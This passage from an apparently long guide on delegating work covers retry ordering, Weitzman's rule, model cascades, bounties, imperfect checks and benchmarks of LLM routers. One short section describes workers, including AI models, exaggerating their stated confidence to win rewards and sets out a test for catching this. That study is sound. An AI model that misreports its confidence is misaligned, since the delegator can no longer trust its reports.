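Suppose the delegator will try workers A and B in turn until one succeeds. The chance that at least one succeeds is the same in either order, so only the expected cost differs. Trying A first saves B's cost whenever A succeeds, which is worth p_A × c_B on average. Trying B first saves p_B × c_A. A should therefore go first if

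c_A / p_A < c_B / p_B.

The delegator should start with the worker whose cost divided by success probability is lowest. This ratio is about 167 for worker 2 and 200 for workers 1 and 3, so worker 2 goes first. The other two can follow in either order, and the total is 130 both ways.

The ratio is also the subtask value at which a worker's attempt breaks even, so the delegator should stop when the next worker's ratio exceeds the subtask's value. The value doesn't affect the order. Worker 3 was the better choice for images worth more than 500 when only one attempt was allowed, but with retries, starting with worker 2 is better by 30 at any value above 200.

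Retries also make errors in the estimates less harmful. With one attempt, worker 3 became the better choice when worker 2's true success probability fell below 0.83, but with retries that threshold drops to 0.75. Sometimes the worker with the lowest surplus should go first. If worker 1's cost fell to 80, its surplus from a single attempt would be only 70, but its ratio would be 160. Starting with worker 1 would then yield 135, compared with 132 for starting with worker 2.

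### Weitzman's rule

This ordering is a special case of a rule from Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. A searcher, whom he calls Pandora, has several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown reward x and costs c to open, and in the end she keeps only the best reward she has found. Each box has a *reservation price*, z, which solves

c = the average of max(x − z, 0).

A box's reservation price is the value z such that, if Pandora already had a reward of z, she would gain nothing on average by opening the box. Her best policy is to keep opening the closed box with the highest reservation price until her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. She can calculate each box's reservation price without considering the other boxes.

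For a worker who either succeeds or fails, the equation becomes c = p × (v − z), so z = v − c/p. This gives z = 133 for worker 2 and z = 100 for the other two.

The general rule also covers results that vary in quality, and the option it ranks first may be worth less on its own than another. In Weitzman's example, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to research and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chance. Omega costs 20 to research and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Ignoring the delays in Weitzman's version, alpha alone is worth 62.5 and omega alone 28. But alpha's reservation price is 70 and omega's is 140, so the company should research omega first. That plan is worth 78, compared with 75 for starting with alpha, because success with omega makes research on alpha unnecessary and alpha is still available if omega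 fails.

The rule assumes that the boxes' rewards are independent, that Pandora opens one box at a time, and that she has time to open them all. If the company could research only one technology, for example, it should choose alpha. Weitzman notes that the best policy can become very complicated when one result gives information about the others.

### Trying the same worker again

If worker 2's failures were pure bad luck, the company should keep hiring it until it succeeded. Its ratio would stay at 167, and the expected surplus would be 133 instead of 130. But a failure is also evidence about the worker's ability. If the company started with a Beta(9, 1) prior, worker 2's ratio would rise to 183 after one failure and to 200 after two, equal to worker 3's.

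A failure may also mean that the subtask is hard. In *Escalate on Failure*, Hudes (2026) gave one AI model up to ten quick tries at each of 225 programming exercises, showing it the failed test results each time. The model solved 40% of the exercises on the first try. Of those still unsolved before each later try, it solved 61% on the second, 44% on the third and 7% on the fourth. It solved only nine exercises on tries four to ten, for a total of 205. When Hudes instead switched the model to a slower reasoning mode after four quick tries, it solved 215 to 217.

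Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, distinguish three causes of failure that call for different responses. The delegator should stop or bring in a human if the subtask is too hard for any available worker, choose a stronger worker if the current one is too weak, and simply try again only after a bad run. They found that 45% of the failures in seven models' attempts at 500 software issues were on 64 issues that none of the models solved.

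They also found little benefit in matching a model to each issue. Sending every failed issue to one fixed second model raised the share solved by 6.9 percentage points, assuming the delegator could detect every failure. Choosing the best model for each issue in advance, with only one attempt, added 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. The benefit of a second model came mainly from having a second attempt. If failures are independent, the second attempt should go to the better model, even if that model also made the first. For example, two attempts by a model that succeeds 70% of the time would solve 91% of issues, while one attempt by that model and one by a model that succeeds 60% of the time would solve 88%.

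### Setting two workers to work at once

The film company could also start workers 1 and 2 at the same time. At least one would succeed 95% of the time, so the expected surplus would be 0.95 × 300 − 250 = 35. Adding worker 1 raises the chance of success by only five percentage points, which increases the expected value by 15 but costs 100.

When there is time for only one round of attempts, a simultaneous backup is worthwhile if

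(chance that the first worker fails) × (chance that the backup then succeeds) × v > the backup's cost.

Suppose worker 3 is busy. With a deadline this close, hiring both of the other workers is better than hiring worker 2 alone if the images are worth more than 2,000. If they are worth 3,000, the surplus is 2,600 with both workers and 2,550 with worker 2 alone.

If the company has time to wait, calling worker 1 only after worker 2 fails is better than starting both at once, however valuable the images are, because it gives the same 95% chance of success and costs 90 less on average. If late delivery reduces the value of the images, starting both at once is better only if the reduction is more than 1,800. Duplication is easier to justify when attempts are cheap, as they often are with AI models. If worker 1's attempt cost 10 and there were time for only one round, adding worker 1 would be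 worthwhile for any images worth more than 200.

Correlated failures make a backup less useful. Suppose worker 2 usually fails because the company's source files are faulty, so that worker 1 succeeds in only 20% of the cases where worker 2 fails, instead of 50%. Starting both at once would then be justified only if the images were worth more than 5,000. If they were worth 300, calling worker 1 after worker 2 failed would lose 40 on average. Even worker 3 would be worth calling only if its chance of success were still above two in three.

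### Cascades of AI models

A *cascade* tries AI models in sequence, usually from cheap to strong, and stops at the first answer that passes a check. If checking is free and accurate, trying the cheap model first saves money on average when its probability of success is higher than its cost divided by the strong model's cost. For example, a model that costs a twentieth as much as the strong one saves money if it succeeds more than 5% of the time.

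Cascades of language models go back to *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It trains a small model to score each answer's reliability from 0 to 1. It also learns which models to use, in what order, and the score at which to accept each one's answer, while keeping the average cost within a budget. In one example, the task was to predict gold price movements from news headlines. FrugalGPT asked GPT-J first and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it asked J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 only if that answer also scored too low. This cost 80% less than always using GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate, partly because the cheaper models were right on some headlines that GPT-4 got wrong. The largest saving in the study was 98%.

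*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes two later systems that check answers in other ways. One asks the model to verify its own answer, and the other passes the question on when several answers disagree. Belloni, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading*, apply Weitzman's rule directly. Their method learns a request-dependent reservation price for each model, and its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests.

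These savings do not always carry over to long tasks. Alazraki and colleagues tested a version of FrugalGPT alongside SALE, the auction in which models bid with plans.

| Tasks | Cascade: solved | Cascade: price per million tokens | Largest model: solved | Largest model: price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, all | 50.4% | $0.57 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Coding, easiest | 97.5% | $0.39 | 95.0% | $0.36 |
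| Coding, hardest | 10.1% | $0.61 | 22.8% | $0.36 |
| Search, all | 61.0% | $0.51 | 63.8% | $0.36 |

The cascade cost more because every failed attempt was a complete run, with many steps and tool calls. On the hardest coding tasks, its price equals the combined price of the three largest models, so it seems to have run all three on most of those tasks. It solved fewer tasks because the scoring model could not reliably evaluate the results of long tasks.

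With a reliable check, a cascade can save money on coding too. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) used recorded runs to simulate one on 466 software repair tasks. A small model went first, and a large model restarted the task if the small one failed or took more than two hours. The cascade used 16.4% less computing time than the large model alone and solved 73.4% of the tasks instead of 71.2%. A router that knew each task's difficulty in advance would have saved 17.9% of computing time. However, the average task took 84.5 minutes with the cascade instead of 41.6, so it suits background work better than work someone is waiting for. The simulation also checked answers with the benchmark's own grading tests, which a company fixing a new bug would not have.

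According to *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024), a cascade is better than choosing in advance only if seeing the answer gives the delegator much better information about its quality. The savings from sending easy requests to a cheaper model also depend on how long the hard requests are. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) consider a system that sends 2% of requests to an expensive model and the rest to a model 25 times cheaper. If all requests are equally long, this costs about one seventeenth as much as always using the expensive model. If the hard requests are 100 times as long as the rest, it saves only about a third.

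### When the check makes mistakes

A check can mistakenly accept failed work (a *false pass*) or reject good work (a *false alarm*). Suppose the film company's check passes 30% of failed batches and rejects 10% of good ones. If it rejects worker 2's images, the company discards them and hires worker 3.

| Result of worker 2's attempt | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Good and accepted | 81% | The company gets 300 |
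| Good but rejected | 9% | The company hires worker 3 unnecessarily |
| Failed but accepted | 3% | The company gets nothing |
| Failed and rejected | 7% | The company hires worker 3 |

The expected surplus is 0.81 × 300 − 150 + 0.16 × 100 = 109, which is less than the 120 from hiring worker 2 and accepting whatever it delivers. Compared with a perfect check, false passes lower the surplus by 3 and false alarms lower it by 18. False alarms do more harm because worker 2 is usually right, so most rejected batches are good. Even with no false passes, the check would be worth using only if it rejected fewer than about 5.6% of good batches.

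The company should instead hire worker 3 from the start if each failed batch it accepts causes a further loss of more than 300 after delivery.

False passes also limit what repeated attempts can achieve. If the company used the same check and kept hiring worker 1 until a batch passed, only 75% of the accepted batches would be good, however many attempts it allowed. A single attempt by worker 2 is good 90% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same limit with AI models that wrote short programs. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the basic tests but failed more thorough ones, so some could not match one attempt by a strong model even with unlimited retries. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts, and for some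 weak models it was zero.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how often an AI model checking another's maths accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. The same checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a very small model but 55% of those from a much larger one, whose mistakes were more convincing. On harder problems, a stronger checker missed only about 5% of the errors. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. The cascade then sent nearly half the questions to the expensive model.

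### Bounties

In a *bounty system*, several workers may pursue the same subtask, and the delegator pays only the first to finish. *Bounty Hunters and Multiagent Task Allocation*, by Wicke, Freelan and Luke, describes a system in which the bounty rises until someone completes the task. Workers announce which task they have chosen and can work on only one at a time. The winner receives the bounty that was on offer when it committed to the task.

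If the bounty rises too fast, workers gain by waiting. Suppose it starts at b and rises by r per hour, and the work takes m hours. A worker who starts immediately earns b/m per hour, while one who waits n hours earns (b + n × r)/(n + m). Waiting raises hourly earnings only if r is greater than b/m.

By offering a bounty, the film company can get its contractors to attempt the task in the right order without knowing their costs or abilities. A worker with no competition breaks even when the bounty equals the worker's cost divided by the worker's probability of success. A bounty of 180 would attract only worker 2, and raising it to just over 200 if worker 2 failed would attract one of the others. The company would keep about 118 of the surplus of 130. This works only if the contractors know their own chances of success and worker 2 doesn't hold out for a higher bounty.

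Competition makes a bounty less attractive. Suppose the bounty is 300, an attempt costs worker 1 100, and workers 1 and 2 are equally likely to finish first when both succeed. If worker 1 races worker 2, it is paid 27.5% of the time, or 82.5 on average, so it loses money on average. A worker that fails loses only its own effort, whereas under a contract with penalties for failure it would also owe the penalty.

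Wicke and colleagues tested bounties with four simulated robots that fetched balls from a field and learned which balls suited them. They compared the bounties with an auction-like rule that gave each ball to only one robot. The table shows the total bounty on unfinished tasks at the end, so lower is better.

| Situation | Bounties | Exclusive assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3,477 | 3,408 |
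| Two extra robots move at a tenth of normal speed | 5,625 | 7,334 |
| Some balls unexpectedly slow down one robot | 3,497 | 3,762 |

Exclusive assignment was slightly better in stable conditions because no two robots chased the same ball. Bounties were better when a slow robot could hold up a task, since a faster one could overtake it.

Letting robots abandon tasks had mixed results. When Wicke and colleagues allowed it only after the robots had finished learning, the total rose from 3,558 to 4,178. *Bounty Hunting and Human-Agent Group Task Allocation* (Wicke and Luke, 2017) describes later experiments in which robots that could abandon tasks did better than the auction, both with unreliable partners and with unexpectedly hard tasks. The results may differ because the robots in the later experiments were free to switch tasks while they adapted.

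### Deadlines, partial work and taking a subtask back

Whether to take a subtask back should depend on the remaining cost and the current chance of success, not on what the worker has already spent. Suppose worker 2 needs another 50 to finish, and worker 3 could still start afterwards. The company should let worker 2 continue if its chance of success is above 25%, because its remaining cost divided by that chance is then below worker 3's ratio of 200. If waiting would leave no time for worker 3, the company has to choose between them now, and should replace worker 2 if its chance is below 50%.

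The company should therefore work backwards from the deadline. If the images are due in five days and worker 3 needs two days, the company has to decide by the end of the third day. It should agree on that date with worker 2 in advance and ask for the finished scenes then.

Partial work can make switching more attractive. If worker 3 could use worker 2's finished scenes and complete the rest for 120, the company should switch when worker 2's chance of success falls below about 42%, even if there is time to try both workers. But earlier attempts can mislead the next worker. In Hudes's experiment, the model solved 219 and 222 exercises in two runs where it switched to reasoning mode in a new conversation, compared with 215 to 217 when it kept the old one. The difference is small, but it suggests passing on checked results without the failed reasoning.

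Running past a time limit is often a better reason to step in than a prediction that the work is going badly. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, when the small model could solve a task, it tended to do so within a limited time. Shi and Assunção studied programs that predict failure from a model's work in progress, and found that the predictions reflected almost nothing beyond how hard the issue was and which model was working on it. A delegator cannot use such a prediction to judge whether a new attempt would help.

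Before reassigning a subtask with irreversible effects, such as sending a payment, the delegator should make sure the first worker has stopped and find out what it has already done. If several capable workers have failed in different ways, the subtask is probably the problem, and the delegator should rewrite it, split it up or leave it undone.

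## Testing whether an allocation method works

A router, auction or orchestrator is worth using only if it chooses workers better than a much simpler method would. The usual test is to have every worker attempt every task in a set, grade the results, and calculate what each method's choices would have scored.

### Four baselines

Suppose half of the film company's batches are still images and half are animation. Worker 1 succeeds on 80% of the stills and 20% of the animation, which averages to its original success rate of 50%. Workers 2 and 3 each succeed as often on stills as on animation. Each batch is worth 300, and the costs are as before.

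| Way of choosing | Average surplus per batch |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 90 |
| Best single worker (worker 2) | 120 |
| Best worker for each type (worker 1 for stills, worker 2 for animation) | 130 |
| Hindsight oracle | 172.5 |

The hindsight oracle assigns each subtask to the cheapest worker who would succeed, based on how every worker's attempt would turn out. No real method can do better, and most cannot perform nearly as well.

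Hiring worker 2 every time would earn the company 120, so a method that earns less is not worth using. A method that earns between 120 and 130 is an improvement, but a two-line list of who does what would earn more. Choosing workers at random shows how much of the earnings come from having good workers rather than from the allocation method.

### A fair comparison

A comparison of allocation methods is fair only if they all choose from the same workers. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate than the best single model. But that router used its own list of models, so its lower accuracy may be due more to the list than to how it chooses from it.

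The comparison must also include every cost, such as bids, checks and failed attempts. If each of the three contractors spends 4 on inspecting a batch and writing a bid, and the company ends up paying for it, an auction that chooses as well as the two-line list earns 118, which is less than hiring worker 2 every time. List prices are a poor guide to the cost of AI models. One model in LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* had a list price for output that was a quarter of the flagship's, but it was only 2.7 times cheaper in practice because it wrote far more reasoning before each answer. Response time may matter too. On one benchmark, Li and colleagues estimated that two models with similar accuracy and cost took 262 and 32 seconds to respond.

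The final test should use tasks that played no part in building the method. The delegator can train the method on one set of tasks, choose its settings on a second, and score it once on a third. The delegator should also choose the baseline, the best single worker, before the final test. If it picks that worker from the final results, the winner's curse inflates the baseline's score and makes the method look worse than it is.

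A test needs many tasks to detect a small gain. Suppose that on 10% of tasks, one method succeeds and the other fails. With 300 tasks, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. For a difference of one point to be twice the standard error, the test needs 4,000 tasks.

AI models add another source of variation. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models on 294 questions twice with identical settings that should have minimised randomness, yet 5.37% of the individual scores changed. Five different models ranked as the best single model across ten variations in how Lee marked and counted the answers.

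How answers are graded can affect the results of a test more than how workers are chosen. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) compared an AI judge with a check of whether the final answer matched the correct one. Their scores differed by 13 percentage points on a general-knowledge benchmark and by 10.3 on a medical one, partly because the judge gave credit for good explanations. The paper recommends using both methods and investigating where they disagree.

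### Testing whether misreporting pays

A mechanism with payments needs a further test, because workers may change their reports to earn more. In a simulation, the delegator knows each worker's true cost and success probability, so it can search for profitable lies:

1. Have every worker report honestly, and calculate one worker's expected profit.
2. Change that worker's report, keep the others the same, and run the mechanism again.
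3. Try a wide range of false reports and record the largest gain over honesty.
4. Repeat the search for the other workers, and with different costs, abilities and rival reports.

For the film company, the search would find that worker 1 gains 80 by claiming certainty when payments depend on claims, and would find no gain when payments depend on results.

The fourth step should include rivals who lie, to show whether honesty is always a worker's best choice or only when the others are honest too (an ex-post equilibrium). The delegator should also let pairs of workers coordinate their reports. If the delegator learns from results, it has to add up each worker's profit over many rounds, because a lie that loses money now may win more work later.

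This kind of search can reveal a profitable lie but cannot prove that none exists. It is most useful when the delegator has changed a mechanism that came with such a proof, for example by replacing true costs with predictions or the best assignment with a quick approximation.

A separate question is whether real workers would find and use such a lie. To test this with AI models, the delegator could give them the same tasks with and without a reward for winning. If their stated confidence rises with the reward but their success rate does not, they are exaggerating.

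### How routers compare with the baselines

In January 2026, Li and colleagues published the most extensive comparison of routers with these baselines, covering 33 models, 21 datasets and ten routers. In one part, the routers chose among 20 small models of similar size.

| Way of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
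| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% |
| Hindsight oracle | 91.6% |

The best router gained 3.9 percentage points over the best single model, out of a possible 23.6. Using the best model for each dataset did slightly better, but that requires knowing which dataset each question comes from and which model did best on it. The leading routers all scored about the same, including a clustering router that needs no neural network training. Li and colleagues think much of the gain may come from recognising broad differences between questions, such as maths versus code.

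Routers did badly on questions that few models could answer. On 410 of the test questions, at most three of the 20 models were right. Two of the leading routers chose a correct model for 23% to 25% of these questions. Choosing at random would have worked for at most 15%, so the routers had learned only a little.

In the other part, the routers chose among 13 larger models, all since superseded, with very different prices. The best single model was GPT-5. The top routers were up to 4% more accurate, or matched its accuracy while spending up to 31.7% less. Several other routers, including OpenRouter's, did not beat it. Routing therefore seems more useful for saving money than for raising accuracy, provided the delegator first checks the router against the best single model.

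*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods on each benchmark differed by 0.22 percentage points on average, and none of the differences that Lu and colleagues could test was statistically significant. A nearest-neighbour router averaged 76.95%, compared with 77.01% for the top method, but the best routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

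Two good routers can score about the same even when they choose different models for as many as 70% of the questions, because each gains about as many correct answers from the disagreement as it loses. Lu and colleagues found that routers mainly learn which models are strong overall, and keep choosing them even for questions that those models get wrong. Questions that only a few models answered correctly made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark, but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

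Lu and colleagues increased the training data from 23,000 to 302,000 questions, tripled the size of the network that represents each question, and trained that network specifically for routing. These changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points, leaving them 13.3 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router with the extra data and the larger network, but without the routing-specific training, did just as well. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need information that the question does not contain, such as the beginning of each model's attempt. The auction that asks models for plans is one way to get some of this information.

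### How much of the oracle gap is luck?

A better router might close the gap between the best routers and the oracle, but the gap may also exist because the oracle chooses after the results are known.

Suppose ten workers each succeed half the time, at random, on every task. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 0.999,

so the hindsight oracle scores 99.9%. A router has to choose before the attempt, and every worker it could choose has a 50% chance. No router can exceed 50% on average, so the whole gap is luck.

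The film company faces the same uncertainty. If success within each type of image is luck, no method that allows a single attempt can earn more than 130 on average. If success depends on something visible in the batch, such as the amount of fur or water, a good enough method could earn up to 172.5. If each contractor attempted each batch once, the oracle's result would be 172.5 in either case.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the luck from the rest. An earlier version had the title *How much of the routing gap is real?* The most a router could achieve is to choose, for each question, the model with the highest probability of success. If the models' attempts are independent, the hindsight oracle exceeds this by

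(chance that the best model fails) × (chance that at least one other model succeeds).

Chen estimated this amount using 11 open models, each of which answered every question 30 times. It was 0.37 percentage points on school maths, 3.54 on competition maths and 5.10 on graduate-level science. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers fairly consistent, so luck could add more at other settings.

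The percentage of the routing gap that these figures represent depends on the router's score. On the science questions, where the oracle scores 87.8%, the 5.1 points would be 29% of the gap for a router that scores 70% and 65% for one that scores 80%.

Luck can account for much more of the gap when the workers are nearly identical. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of one model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each copy attempted each of 240 geometry problems 16 times, and a problem counted as covered if the copy solved it in at least 10% of its attempts. The oracle covered 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best copy.

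Pooling all 80 results for each problem and dealing them back to the five copies at random removed any real difference between the copies, but the gap still averaged 9.6 points. The original gap was 1.7 points larger, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 64 new attempts per copy, the original gap shrank to 5.8 points.

A delegator can run this shuffling test on stored results before paying for a router, and can also calculate how accurate the router would have to be. In the experiment, some copies covered the problem and others didn't on 23.3% of the problems. To beat the best single copy, a router would have to choose a copy that did on more than 51.8% of those. The shuffling test can miss small advantages, and it detected a true gap of about 5 points in only half of simulations. It did find real differences when Cakiroglu and colleagues trained copies more intensively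 on different data.

Repeated attempts do not entirely remove the problem, because the winner's curse still affects the estimated success rates. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on each task in 16 benchmarks. Most of these researchers work at Martian, which develops model routers. They found that the winner's curse inflated the estimated accuracy of a perfect router by up to 8.7%. After they corrected for this, choosing the best model for each task would still have raised average accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%. Their headline figure, an 82% reduction in errors, is much larger because they assumed that a free and perfect judge can pick the best of many finished answers.

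### The repeated-sampling check

Lu and colleagues checked whether luck explained the gap between their oracle and the best router, which had scored 68.4%. They had nine models answer each of 5,000 test questions ten times, and counted a model as correct on a question if most of its answers were. The oracle's score fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, so its lead over the router shrank only from 14.3 points to 13.3.

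This is good evidence that rare lucky answers are not the main cause. In Chen's example, ten workers each succeed 10% of the time, and the hindsight oracle scores 65%. The oracle would score almost zero under a majority vote over ten attempts.

The check is weaker for workers who succeed about half the time. If ten such workers each make ten attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds six or more times, so the majority-vote oracle would still score about 99%, although no router could exceed 50%. Lu and colleagues also kept the router's original score, which came from single answers, instead of rescoring its choices by majority vote.

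A stricter check is to use half of the attempts to choose the best worker for each task, then score that worker on the other half. For workers who succeed at random half the time, this correctly gives 50% on average. When Cakiroglu and colleagues did this with their five copies, the 11.3-point gap fell to 2.0 points. The same check on Lu and colleagues' repeated answers would show more clearly how much of their gap a router could capture.

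### How much is task type?

Lee reports that choosing one model for each type of task closes most of the gap between using the best single model throughout and choosing the best model for each question. The 294 questions covered seven task types, including coding, maths and using software tools, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee counted a model as correct only if it was right in both runs. The best single model answered 245 questions correctly, and for 29 of the questions it missed, another model was correct. Choosing by task type recovered 21 of those 29, and choosing by language as well recovered two more.

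A fixed list can also save money. Lee's final list answered 262 questions for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 for $7.69. However, Lee used the same questions to choose the models and to score them, with only 42 questions of each type, so the list would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

Task type explains much less of the gap in the other large studies. In Li and colleagues' test, choosing the best model for each dataset recovered only 5.1 of the 23.6 points between the best single model and the oracle, or 22%, compared with Lee's 72%. When Lu and colleagues looked at four subject areas separately, the best router in each was still 6.5 to 15.6 points below the oracle.

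Differences between the tests may explain much of this. Lee used recent, stronger models and task types that have little in common, which favours a fixed list. Lee also required two correct answers, which removes some lucky successes that Li and colleagues' oracle would count. Some remain, since ten workers who each succeed half the time would still give Lee's oracle a score of 94%.

Chen's results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues. Luck worth up to 5 points would leave much of a 10-to-30-point gap unexplained, and the finding about five nearly identical copies doesn't rule out different strengths among models from different companies. The remaining disagreement is about how much a better router could gain once the delegator has a good list of which model to use for each type of task.

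### Repeatable but unpredictable results

A result can be repeatable but still hard to predict. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested eight small models with settings that should give the same answer on every run. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points on four benchmarks. The confidence intervals for this gap were above zero on all four, even after accounting for the best model having been picked from the same results. But the best router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap.

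Three of the four benchmarks were multiple choice. If eight models each guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 90% of the time, and that model will repeat its lucky guess on every run. A router cannot identify the right guess unless it can answer the question itself. Guessing cannot explain the 20-point gap on the fourth benchmark, where the models had to work out answers to school maths problems.

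Sometimes a router can improve results very little. *CO · FAILURE* (2026) gives results for 67 models on 330 maths questions. The best model answered 98.8% correctly, and at least one model answered each question correctly, so a perfect router would add only 1.2 percentage points. The project originally reported 17 questions that no model answered correctly, but inspection showed that 16 of these were marking errors and the other was an answer that had been cut off.

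### Long tasks

Very little of this evidence covers long subtasks with many steps. Lu and colleagues tested single questions, as did Chen, Lee, and Shihab and colleagues. Li and colleagues included some software repair and customer-service tasks, but these were a small part of their benchmark.

Fowler and colleagues included two benchmarks for AI agents. On a set of terminal tasks, the best single model solved 40.8%, and choosing the best model for each task would have raised that to 49.0%. On a coding benchmark, the figures were 85.5% and 96.0%. Each run used the same model from start to finish, so these figures don't measure the gain from changing models partway through. Shi and Assunção found almost no gain from choosing the best model for each software issue in advance.

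Long tasks are expensive to test. The best model's attempts at the terminal tasks cost an average of $2.61 each, so ten attempts at each of 500 such tasks would cost about $13,000 for one model. Stored results are also less useful, because each step depends on what earlier workers did, and three workers and ten steps allow 59,049 possible sequences of workers. A cheaper test is to change the worker at one randomly chosen step, run the rest of the job, and see whether the final result changes. Repeating this at different steps shows where the choice of worker matters.

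### Common signs of trouble

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The method beats random choice but not the best single worker | One worker is best at nearly everything, or the estimates favour overconfident workers | Count how often the method picks each worker, and compare predicted with actual success |
| The method beats the best single worker but not a fixed list | It has learned only broad task types | Use the list, or test for gains within each type |
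| The lead disappears on new work | The test tasks resembled the training tasks | Hold back all tasks from one source |
| The oracle is far ahead of every method | Luck, guessing or real strengths that the method cannot predict | Choose workers from half of the repeated attempts and score them on the rest |
| Every worker fails the same task | A marking error or a faulty task | Read the task and the answers |
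| Savings are smaller than expected | Long answers, retries, bids or checks | Compare total bills |
| The winner changes when the test is repeated | Too few tasks, or inconsistent workers | Repeat the test unchanged and add more tasks |
| Bids rise but success rates do not | Workers gain by exaggerating | Search for profitable false reports |
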